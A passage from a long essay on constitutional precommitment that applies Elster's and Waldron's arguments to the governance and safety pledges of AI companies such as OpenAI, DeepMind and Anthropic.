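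This case also contradicts Seip's "never", since a government deliberately restricted its own later choices. But it did so to win other people's trust rather than to master a weakness of its own, so the case is consistent with Elster's weaker claim. In Elster's terms this was strategic precommitment, like the firm's acceptance of a union, because a government that could borrow just as cheaply on its word alone would have no need to earmark taxes.

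It is also unclear whether the government's successors benefited as it did. By 1750 the British debt stood at £78 million, and taxpayers who had never agreed to the older loans were paying interest on them. Madison would have asked what they had received in return. Jefferson wanted debts to lapse after nineteen years partly to make lenders more cautious, because he thought easy credit encouraged war, and the English government had first used its new credit to fight France.

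## Waldron's objection from disagreement, and the answers to it

Waldron can grant Holmes that a people needs a procedure before it can decide anything, but he denies that settling on one is precommitment. When the nine villages agree to vote on each pair of bridge sites, they rule out no site, and whichever wins will be a valid choice. Someone who precommits, by contrast, wants to prevent a particular choice. Kis reports that Waldron calls such an agreement a "procedural pre-decision" and takes his model of real precommitment from Elster's account of Ulysses.

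In his essay *Precommitment and Disagreement*, which became a chapter of *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron asks whether a bill of rights fits the model of precommitment. A bill of rights lists freedoms that ordinary laws may not infringe, and in many countries courts enforce it through judicial review. In *Are Constitutions Legitimate?* (2007), Marmor states the usual defence, which is that people know in advance that democratic decisions may go terribly wrong in certain areas, so they remove those areas from majority control. Marmor casts the framer as Ulysses and democratic procedures as the Sirens' potential victims, so even in this sympathetic version the framer who gives the order is not the one in danger.

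### Panic and delay

Senator Stockton's remark about sane moments and chains likens a nation to Ulysses, who expected to lose his judgement for a while. Waldron replies that mass hysteria passes. A rule that made parliament wait would deal with it and still let the majority decide once it had calmed down. Fear of hysteria therefore does not justify a rule that for generations stops a simple majority from changing a basic principle, or one that gives judges the last word on it.

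Suppose that after a bombing, 220 of a legislature's 300 members want to intern a religious minority without trial. If they had to wait three months, the bill might lose most of its support. But if 170 members still want it after the wait and a general election, opponents can no longer credibly attribute that support to temporary panic, though they may still think internment a grave injustice.

Rules that delay decisions usually exempt emergencies, and a frightened majority will always think its business urgent. The French assembly of 1789, for example, exempted urgent matters from its rule against same-day debate. So Waldron has shown that panic is a poor reason for lasting entrenchment, but he has not shown that delay can contain every panic.

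### Disagreement in good faith

Waldron argues that most lasting conflicts over rights are between people who disagree in good faith, not between a sane majority and a deranged one. Suppose a constitution forbids any law that abridges freedom of speech, and 180 of the 300 framers think a cap on election spending would abridge it. Thirty years later, 180 of 300 legislators think a cap would protect free speech, because rich donors are drowning out everyone else. Both majorities care about free speech and have thought hard about the question. Only the number of people holding each view has changed. If the courts follow the framers' reading and an amendment takes 200 votes, the opinion of 120 legislators prevails over that of 180.

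Ulysses could say which of his two states of mind deserved obedience, and he would have said the same the next day, but nobody can say whether the framers' majority or a later one deserves it. As Kis puts Waldron's point, there is no reason to treat the framers' opinion as the community's genuine one and the later opinion as inauthentic, or to treat the opinion of a majority of judges as the genuine one.

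In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron also applies the objection to a single person. A woman who has long been torn between religious views settles on one, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, telling him not to return it even if she asks. Months later her doubts return and she asks for the key. She is neither drunk nor bewitched, so if the friend refuses, he is siding with one of her considered views against another. The case for self-binding is weak whenever the later self is thinking as clearly as the earlier one.

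Waldron allows that questions about rights may have right answers. According to *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on his book, he favours emotivism, the theory that moral terms mainly express feelings rather than convey information, but he does not rest his argument on it. He says that scientists who disagree usually share a method for settling the matter, whereas each side in a moral dispute has its own view of what counts as a justification. Even if there is a right answer about spending caps, judges and legislators alike have only their opinions of what it is.

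Waldron objects to bills of rights on the basis of rights themselves. He argues that when we say people have rights, we credit them with the ability to think about justice and to see beyond their own interests. He finds it odd to then assume that they will use their votes to crush minorities, which he calls the "predatory view of human nature". He gives special weight to the right to take part in political decisions. A vote in a legislature establishes only which side won, so the losers need not pretend that they now think the other side was right.

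Waldron's argument in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) rests on four assumptions about democratic institutions, courts, a commitment to rights, and disagreement about what those rights are. He separately discusses societies that do not meet these assumptions, as "non-core cases". A country that denies a minority the vote, for example, can hardly defend its laws by saying that everyone took part in making them.

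Waldron's objection overlaps with Elster's remark that society has "neither an ego nor an id", since both men deny that any part of a society can speak as its sane self. Their objections otherwise differ, because Elster looks at who makes a constitution and what they are trying to achieve, while Waldron looks at what the constitution does to people who now disagree with it.

If all the members of an assembly entrench freedom of speech because each fears that he will one day want to silence his critics, Elster could accept this as self-binding. Waldron would still object if most of the members later came to a different view, for reasons they could defend, of what free speech requires. If a party instead adopts a three-month delay purely to hamper its rivals, Elster would call this binding others, but Waldron would have little reason to object, because the majority gets its way in the end.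 Evidence about framers' motives can therefore support Elster's argument without helping Waldron's, while evidence that people disagree about rights can help Waldron's without supporting Elster's.

### Kis on better and worse procedures

Kis accepts that people disagree in good faith, and he is willing to assume that citizens are public-spirited if officials are assumed to be too. But he thinks Waldron wrongly treats one reason for precommitment as the only one. Ulysses had reason to bind himself because his later decision would be worse than his earlier one. A group can have a similar reason, even when its members are calm, if one way of deciding is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. Kis calls this difference between procedures an epistemic asymmetry.

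Waldron has an argument of his own about which procedure is more reliable. As Himma (2009), in *Constitutionalism, Judicial Supremacy, and Judicial Review*, presents it, the United States Congress has more than 500 members and the Supreme Court has nine, so Congress is more likely to get a moral question right. One basis for trusting numbers is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose *n* people, an odd number, vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a probability *p* of choosing the correct one. The probability that the majority is correct is the sum of

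C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this total approaches 1 as the group grows. With *p* at 0.55, a majority of nine judges is right 62 per cent of the time and a majority of 501 legislators about 99 per cent of the time. Even if each judge had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the court would reach only 90 per cent.

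Kis answers that *p* does not stay the same as the group grows. In an electorate of millions, one vote almost never decides the result, so citizens have little reason to inform themselves. Their mistakes may then lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. Taxpayers who do not notice all the taxes they pay will think public services cheaper than they are, and will demand more of them than if they knew the cost. When errors lean the same way, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. With *p* at 0.45, the nine judges are right 38 per cent of the time and the 501 legislators about 1 per cent.

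Kis first uses this argument to defend elected legislatures against referendums. Representatives have paid advisers and more time for public affairs, and one member's vote has a realistic chance of making a difference. They also have to win support from groups unlike their own. He then argues that elections distort decisions in a different way. A party may know that a popular belief is mistaken but act on it because it would otherwise lose office, perhaps to rivals who would do more harm. If the belief concerns a minority's rights, the party's decision harms that minority. Judges who never face re-election do not have this incentive, and they hear individual claimants, who can argue their case in detail. So Kis thinks a legislature subject to judicial review is less likely to deny some citizens equal treatment than a legislature alone.

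Waldron had anticipated arguments of this type. According to the review essay, he argued that people also disagree about who reasons best about rights. Some trust disinterested judges, while others trust people with a stake in the outcome. Some want scholars to decide, but others think academic subtlety distorts the issue. Telling them to give the decision to whoever is most likely to get it right will not settle their dispute.

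Kis replies that we can have evidence about a procedure without agreeing on which decisions are right. This seems correct, since a judge who owns shares in the defendant's company is less reliable than one who does not, even if we have no idea who should win. But the evidence about courts and legislatures is more mixed. Judges are free from electoral pressure, but they are also few and may share a narrow background. Kis concedes that whether courts protect rights better is an empirical question, which would need testing across many countries over long periods. He has shown that precommitment does not require a deranged later self, but not that judicial review is the better procedure.

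Waldron also cannot treat majority rule as neutral. Waluchow (2005), in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, points out that reasonable people dispute majority rule too, and quotes Waldron's own remark that disagreement about constitutional choices seems to go "all the way down". If disagreement were enough to discredit judicial review, it would also discredit majority rule, by which 151 members defeat 149. Waldron therefore has to rely on his claim that equal participation is a form of respect, and people can dispute that claim too.

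Even if Kis is right about courts, his argument gives framers a reason to precommit "the community" to a procedure, and the community includes people not yet born. At the stage of judicial review, he says, precommitment constrains the legislator. His argument justifies binding successors but doesn't show that the framers bind themselves.

### The friend with the car keys

Waldron's other objection concerns the people who enforce the commitment. Suppose a man on his way to a party gives a friend his car keys and tells her not to return them before morning. When he begs for them at midnight, she can refuse without forming any opinion about his driving, just as Jeannette's neighbour did not have to decide when it was safe to return the money.

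Now suppose he told the friend to return the keys whenever it would be reasonable for him to drive. At midnight he has had two drinks in five hours, and his sister has just phoned from a hospital. The friend has to weigh the risk against the emergency, so the man has submitted to her judgement instead of binding himself to his own.

Courts that apply a bill of rights are like a friend who has to judge what is reasonable. Ulysses's crew carried out a definite order, so Kis can describe them as acting like external organs of his body. But judges have to decide what a phrase such as "equal protection" or "cruel and unusual punishment" requires in a case the framers never considered. Marmor adds that judges gain more power as a constitution's terms become more abstract, and that their readings last longer when the constitution is harder to amend.

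The objection is much weaker against constitutional rules that leave little to interpret, such as a two-term limit or a requirement of three votes on three days. Even so, Senegal's Constitutional Council had to decide whether a president's term under the old constitution counted towards the new limit.

In reply, Waluchow welcomes the judges' role. He thinks courts should develop a charter of rights as they develop the common law, the body of law that judges in English-speaking countries have built up case by case. The image of the constitution as a living tree comes from a 1929 ruling by Britain's Privy Council, which held that Canadian women could sit in the Senate. Waluchow notes that, more recently, courts in six Canadian provinces and Yukon treated the ban on same-sex marriage as a violation of the charter's guarantee of equality. Judges who read a charter this way do not enforce the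 framers' particular opinions, which answers much of the complaint that the dead are governing the living.

It also makes the comparison with Ulysses harder to sustain. Waluchow finds "considerable truth" in the comparison but rejects methods of interpretation that treat a charter as a set of fixed precommitments. Rothwell (2017), in *The Constitution of Theseus*, observes that living-tree theorists rely on precommitment only weakly, because for them the original text is at best a starting point. She doubts the common assumption that a commitment can be elastic. If the drinker's friend may gradually revise what counts as reasonable, the drinker can't know what he has agreed to.

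Waluchow has a better answer to the charge that bills of rights insult citizens. People can recognise that conflicting evidence and their own backgrounds affect how they judge questions about rights, without thinking of themselves as predators. They may then welcome review of their decisions by a body less affected by these difficulties. Citizens who adopted a charter for that reason would be trying to bind themselves. This answer does not cover citizens who merely inherited a charter, or framers who wanted to restrain somebody else.

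The philosopher Natalie Stoljar discusses another distinction Waluchow makes, between a community's moral opinions and its moral commitments. Judges could then hold people to their own commitments instead of imposing views on them, which would restore something like the difference between Ulysses's two states. But this works only if the commitments settle questions on which opinions conflict. *Waluchow's Living-Tree Constitutionalism* calls fundamental disagreement about values a difficult hurdle for his theory as a reply to Waldron. In the dispute over election spending, both sides are committed to free speech, but that shared commitment does not settle which side is right.

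Waluchow also points out that legislatures already let unelected judges develop the common law and unelected officials in administrative agencies write detailed rules. If this is democratic, he argues, judicial review is too. Himma objects that a legislature can take those powers back. Many American jurisdictions, for example, replaced the common law on sales contracts with statutes. But Congress cannot overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the constitution with an ordinary statute, and the only formal route is an amendment.

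Himma's objection succeeds against the American system but has less force elsewhere. Section 33 of Canada's charter lets legislatures override some rights for renewable five-year periods. In New Zealand, courts cannot strike down a law for violating the bill of rights. Waluchow's parallel with the common law holds better in both countries because their constitutions bind the legislature less.

Kis argues instead that the objection about independent judgement would also count against elected legislatures. Suppose a woman votes for a party because it promises to adopt a policy whatever happens. Once elected, its members study the question, sincerely change their minds and reject the policy. Her vote has made the result she wanted less likely. Representatives do not take binding orders from voters, and a majority of them may support something that most citizens oppose. If enforcement by people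 who use their own judgement destroys self-government, then Rousseau was right that a people who live under laws made by representatives are in servitude. Waldron cannot accept that conclusion, because he defends elected legislatures as a form of self-government.

Kis holds that people can govern themselves through others without instructing them in advance, as long as they can correct them afterwards. Voters correct representatives by removing them. A legislature can overrule a court by amending the constitution. It can also revise the law the court rejected, pass it again and make the judges reconsider.

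Kis is right that courts cannot be objectionable merely because they judge independently. But it matters to Waldron that an ordinary majority of voters can usually remove a government, whereas correcting a court by amending the constitution takes more than an ordinary majority of legislators. Kis wants amendment to remain difficult. The 180 members who favour a spending cap can pass a revised version and hope that the judges relent, but they cannot overrule the judges. They are entitled to ask, as Waldron does, why the view of the other 120 should prevail.

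### Commitments that nobody chose

In her 2025 dissertation, Rothwell rejects an assumption that she thinks critics and defenders of constitutional precommitment share, which is that a commitment is real only if a person has imposed it on herself. She calls this the agent-dependent condition. Critics say that later generations never chose the constitution, and defenders look for indirect ways in which they did. Rothwell thinks the long argument over democratic legitimacy is largely a substitute for an argument about choice.

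Commitments that nobody chose are familiar from logic. A landlady who believes that all her tenants have paid, and that Ali is one of her tenants, is committed to the conclusion that Ali has paid, even if she has not noticed it.

Even if Rothwell is right, Waldron's main objection remains unanswered. The legislators on both sides of the spending dispute can agree that they are committed to free speech and still ask why judges should enforce one reading of it against a majority that sincerely holds another. Rothwell's account does not justify such enforcement, since a commitment can exist without anyone having a legitimate right to enforce a disputed reading of it. It also gives no example of framers who bound themselves.

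Kis comes closer to such an example with international courts. States that set up a human rights court agree to supervise one another and to be supervised in turn. He describes them as jointly tying their own hands. The government that signs can be among the first to lose a case, so the treaty can bind its makers in effect. If the government signed because it feared what it might do under pressure, the treaty would also be self-binding in aim and motive. If it signed to restrain an opposition party it expected to win the next election, the treaty would be a way of binding others. Kis does not examine which motive governments have had. Waldron's objection would also apply again once voters elected a government that disagreed in good faith with the court about what the treaty's rights require.

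## Whom the founding documents of AI companies bind

A government that joins a human rights court gives outsiders some power over it. A company is in that position from the day it registers, because it exists under a state's law, and courts, regulators and shareholders can hold it to its own documents. This matters for the founders of AI companies, several of whom say they have limited their own later power. Their pledges may be public promises or governing documents, such as a charter that lets a trust choose the directors. Elster was writing about constitutions, so applying his distinction between binding oneself and binding others to these companies is an inference. But the same evidence is relevant in both cases: who wrote the document, whom they wanted to limit, who can change it, and whether it has ever stopped its authors.

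### Outsiders who can hold the rope

Elster's worry that nothing outside a society can enforce its commitments applies much less to a company. For example, a charter might give a trust the right to elect most of the directors. If the chief executive holds an election without the trust, a judge outside the company can void the result.

But outsiders can help only if the law lets them act. OpenAI and Anthropic both operate as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. The purpose in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue directors for balancing these badly. They must hold at least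 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. Members of the public who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, although the purpose is meant to serve them.

Shareholders also consent to a company's rules more plainly than citizens consent to a constitution. Madison had to treat the silence of people who came of age under old laws as agreement. Someone who buys shares can read the rules first and can usually sell if she later dislikes them. This consent makes it easier to justify binding later shareholders, but it doesn't cover people who are affected by a company's technology and own no shares.

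### DeepMind and its buyer

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. The founders had some bargaining power because Facebook had also been interested in the company.

They had much less of it after the sale. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure and that Google had just ended the talks. One idea was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because DeepMind's leaders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge.

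The founders were trying to bind their owner, Google. The structure they asked for might have limited them too, but it would mainly have freed them from Google. They also had no practical way to enforce the terms they had obtained. English and American courts will enforce a contract between a buyer and a seller, but once the sale is complete, the buyer controls the company it bought, and a subsidiary is unlikely to sue the parent that appoints its directors.

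### The 2017 argument over control of OpenAI

OpenAI also began as an attempt to restrain Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that became public mainly through Musk's later lawsuit. In December 2015 they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, which meant the founders could not take its profits.

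By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. According to a timeline published by OpenAI (2024), Musk agreed that summer that a for-profit company was the next step, but in the autumn he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and the others refused. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court when it published the timeline, so it had reason to choose facts that favoured it, but emails from the time support the main point.

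On 20 September two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people across most kinds of intellectual work. They reminded Musk that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, and said it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes them telling Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully, and asking how AGI connected to his political goals.

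Musk replied the same day. He said they could either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote back that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The founders' exchanges illustrate well Seip's claim that people in politics try to bind only others. Musk was afraid of Hassabis, while Sutskever and Brockman feared what Musk might do with sole control and doubted Altman's motives. Musk demanded a commitment from his colleagues. The request from Sutskever and Brockman comes closest to self-binding, because a company that nobody could control alone would have limited them as well. But they were the least likely of the four founders to win sole control, so they gave up little. Their position resembles that of constitutional framers who take out political insurance.

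### Five days in November 2023

Musk left OpenAI in 2018. The next year it created a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors, and capped their returns. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss the chief executive, who by then was Altman.

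On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision, including Ilya Sutskever. Fortune (2023) cited a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how quickly to turn the technology into products and how to reduce possible harm to the public.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed their letter. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him, including Sutskever, gave up their seats.

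The founding arrangement did briefly stop one of its makers. It let founders limit each other, since one co-founder helped remove another with a power that the nonprofit structure had given the board. The reversal also shows that a legal power may achieve little by itself. Altman did not have to persuade a judge that the board had acted unlawfully. A court could have confirmed his removal, but it could not have made 700 people work for his replacement.

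Sánchez-Cuenca's remark that rules hold only as long as people expect them to hold therefore also applies to companies, even though companies have outside enforcers and societies do not. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Employees who own part of a company may be reluctant to enforce limits on its leader.

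### The attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it is based. In May 2025, after discussions with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

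OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of it. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) puts that stake at $130 billion at the time and describes months of tense exchanges with California's attorney general. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A foundation safety committee can hold back a model, and OpenAI must give notice before making major changes to its governance.

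In the same transaction, OpenAI's leaders removed the caps on investors' returns. The caps could one day have sent most of the profits to the nonprofit, which received an ordinary shareholding instead. Public officials stopped the leaders from removing another of their original limits. Because that limit survives at the insistence of people outside the company, it is poor evidence that the founders were binding themselves.

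An outsider who can enforce a limit can also agree to relax it. In June 2026 one observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Jeannette's neighbour had to keep the rent money only until Monday, whereas the attorneys general would have to keep refusing such requests for as long as OpenAI existed. Voters or governors may also replace them with people who disagree with them.

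Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, meanwhile asked a court to enforce what he regarded as the original bargain. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had stolen a charity. He wanted them to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, and he asked the judge to remove both men and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026).

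On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jury found that Musk had known of the conduct by 2021. Musk said he would appeal. SFist reports that an antitrust claim remained undecided.

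The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's founding promises bound its founders. The case shows how much an external enforcer depends on somebody bringing the matter to it in time. It also shows that a vague commitment can lead to a long dispute. In 2017 Musk asked for a firm commitment and received expressions of enthusiasm, and nine years later the two sides were still arguing about what anyone had promised.

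### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020. Their main governing device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

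TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who stressed after Altman's removal that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. The statement is accurate but incomplete, because a company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, and the trust would eventually elect most of them. The trust, which guards the company's mission, would therefore have power over the founders, but only through the board.

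The trust's own position was less secure. In the 2023 design, trustees and stockholders could together change its rules. Trustees and directors could also do so until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders, set to rise over time, could change the rules without the trustees' agreement, which the article describes as a "failsafe" to protect stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

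*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later analysis of the company's charter, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reads the charter as keeping the trust's stock in existence until the trust gives it up, and as forbidding Anthropic to take away the holder's powers before then. Both readings could be right, since the charter may protect the stock while a large majority of stockholders can still rewrite the trust that holds it.

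### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Just before the sale, it created a new class of shares for its founders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary voting would have left him and his colleagues with little power. The table draws on the prospectus, Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the commentator Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

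| Class | Main holders | Votes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | No set date |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No set date |
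| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | With the Class F share |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust now elects four of the seven directors. The founders' share determines who fills the other seats. This arrangement binds others, namely buyers of Class A stock, and Anthropic openly tells them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

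The founders did accept a limit on each other's power. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. No founder can have the sole control that Musk reportedly wanted at OpenAI in 2017.

It is less certain whether the trust can restrain all seven founders together. In June Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. Zvi reads the October prospectus as letting the founders, whom the trust is supposed to watch, overrule it if the employees side with them. If he is right, Anthropic's documents would give its employees a formal vote in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when employees brought Altman back.

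The trust has not faced such a dispute, and its influence would be hard to see from outside. If a director it elected persuaded the founders to drop a plan in a board meeting, the public would probably never hear of it.

The arrangement will restrain the founders' successors much more firmly. The Class F share disappears once most of the founders have gone, but the trust's share has no expiry date, and Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' share ends, the board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that shareholders can replace only some of the directors in any one year. Anthropic's founders wrote this rule to apply to later shareholders but not during the years in which they hold the majority vote, whereas the ban passed by Robespierre's colleagues applied to themselves and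 exempted later legislators.

### The promise to give away the shares

The founders have also each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. This pledge restricts the people who made it, so it is the clearest case of self-binding in these companies' histories. It resembles the public side bets that Elster recommended to smokers, because a founder who kept the money would have to explain why to everyone who remembered the pledge.

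Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If he gives away four-fifths, he keeps about $4 billion. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 13 per cent of the company, and would keep less than 3 per cent if they all did the same.

The founders would still control 50.1 per cent of the general vote after fulfilling their pledge, because Class F's share of the vote does not depend on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98 per cent of his stock and keep his voting power. The pledge therefore limits the founders' wealth but not their power. By contrast, according to Zvi, employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so pledging more gives an employee more influence.

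The pledge might still make the founders more impartial, as Robespierre hoped his ban would make his colleagues. A founder who keeps only a fifth of his shares gains less from a profitable but dangerous decision. But the charities that receive the rest gain more when the share price rises, so a founder who cares about their work still has a reason to want it to rise.

The founders accepted a stricter limit for the benefit of investors, agreeing not to sell most of their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, about twice as long as most other holders had to wait. Buyers might otherwise have feared that the people who knew the company best would sell as soon as they could. This is strategic precommitment, like the English Crown's promises to its lenders.

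## Whom AI companies' safety pledges bind

The Anthropic founders' promise to give away their shares limits their wealth. AI companies have also promised to limit how they train and release their models, mostly in policies, essays and public statements that they can rewrite themselves.

These pledges fall into four kinds. An unconditional limit is a company's commitment in advance not to do something, whatever its competitors do. A matching pledge is a limit that lapses if rivals do not accept it too. A call for law is a company's request that a legislature restrict every company, itself included. An ad hoc pause is a halt that managers decide on when something has gone wrong or they fear it will.

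The unconditional limit is closest to Elster's 1979 account of self-binding. An ad hoc pause is restraint but not precommitment. A captain who sees rocks and turns the ship has used good judgement, but he had not earlier removed his option of sailing on.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme that can take several of these forms. Companies building the most capable AI models would stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, they stop voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they agree to stop together. In a third, a single auditor tests every company's models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause.

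### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to its models' capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered deployment as well as development.

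Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made a large and growing organisation treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that governments would act on the evidence when a model crossed a threshold. So the policy was meant to bind its makers and the staff who joined after them, and to influence rivals by example.

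The pledge had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks requests related to chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic says it could put these safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so its promise to pause had not yet been seriously tested.

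Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed most of the main provisions.

| Subject | Policy from 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place in time | The promise is gone |
| Safeguards | Each capability level brings a required set | Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of others, and separately what the whole industry should do |
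| Later safety levels | Anthropic will define ASL-4 and above when it knows more | Anthropic recommends safeguards for higher capabilities that companies would adopt together |
| Future work | Safeguards are conditions for training and launch | A published roadmap sets goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared" |
| Reporting | Anthropic appoints a responsible officer and updates the policy regularly | Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

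Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The remaining promise therefore depends on what rivals do, so it is closer to a matching pledge.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic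 could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

The first reason is good, because a threshold is a poor trigger if nobody can tell when it has been crossed. The third is a much weaker reason for dropping the promise. Ulysses expected to ask for release and told his crew to tie him tighter when he did. Anthropic had similarly promised to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time, but in 2026 it gave the difficulty of building them as a reason to remove that promise.

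In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Readers who thought Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself had overlooked those passages. But the passages also mean that the limit was less unconditional in 2023 than it appeared.

The policy worked most like a public side bet, in Elster's terms, because breaking it would damage Anthropic's reputation. PC Gamer called the pause Anthropic's "defining safety promise" in a headline, and Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses. Anthropic accepted the criticism and kept the new version. Jeannette's money was safer because her neighbour held it, but nobody outside Anthropic had the power to keep the old policy in force.

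### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

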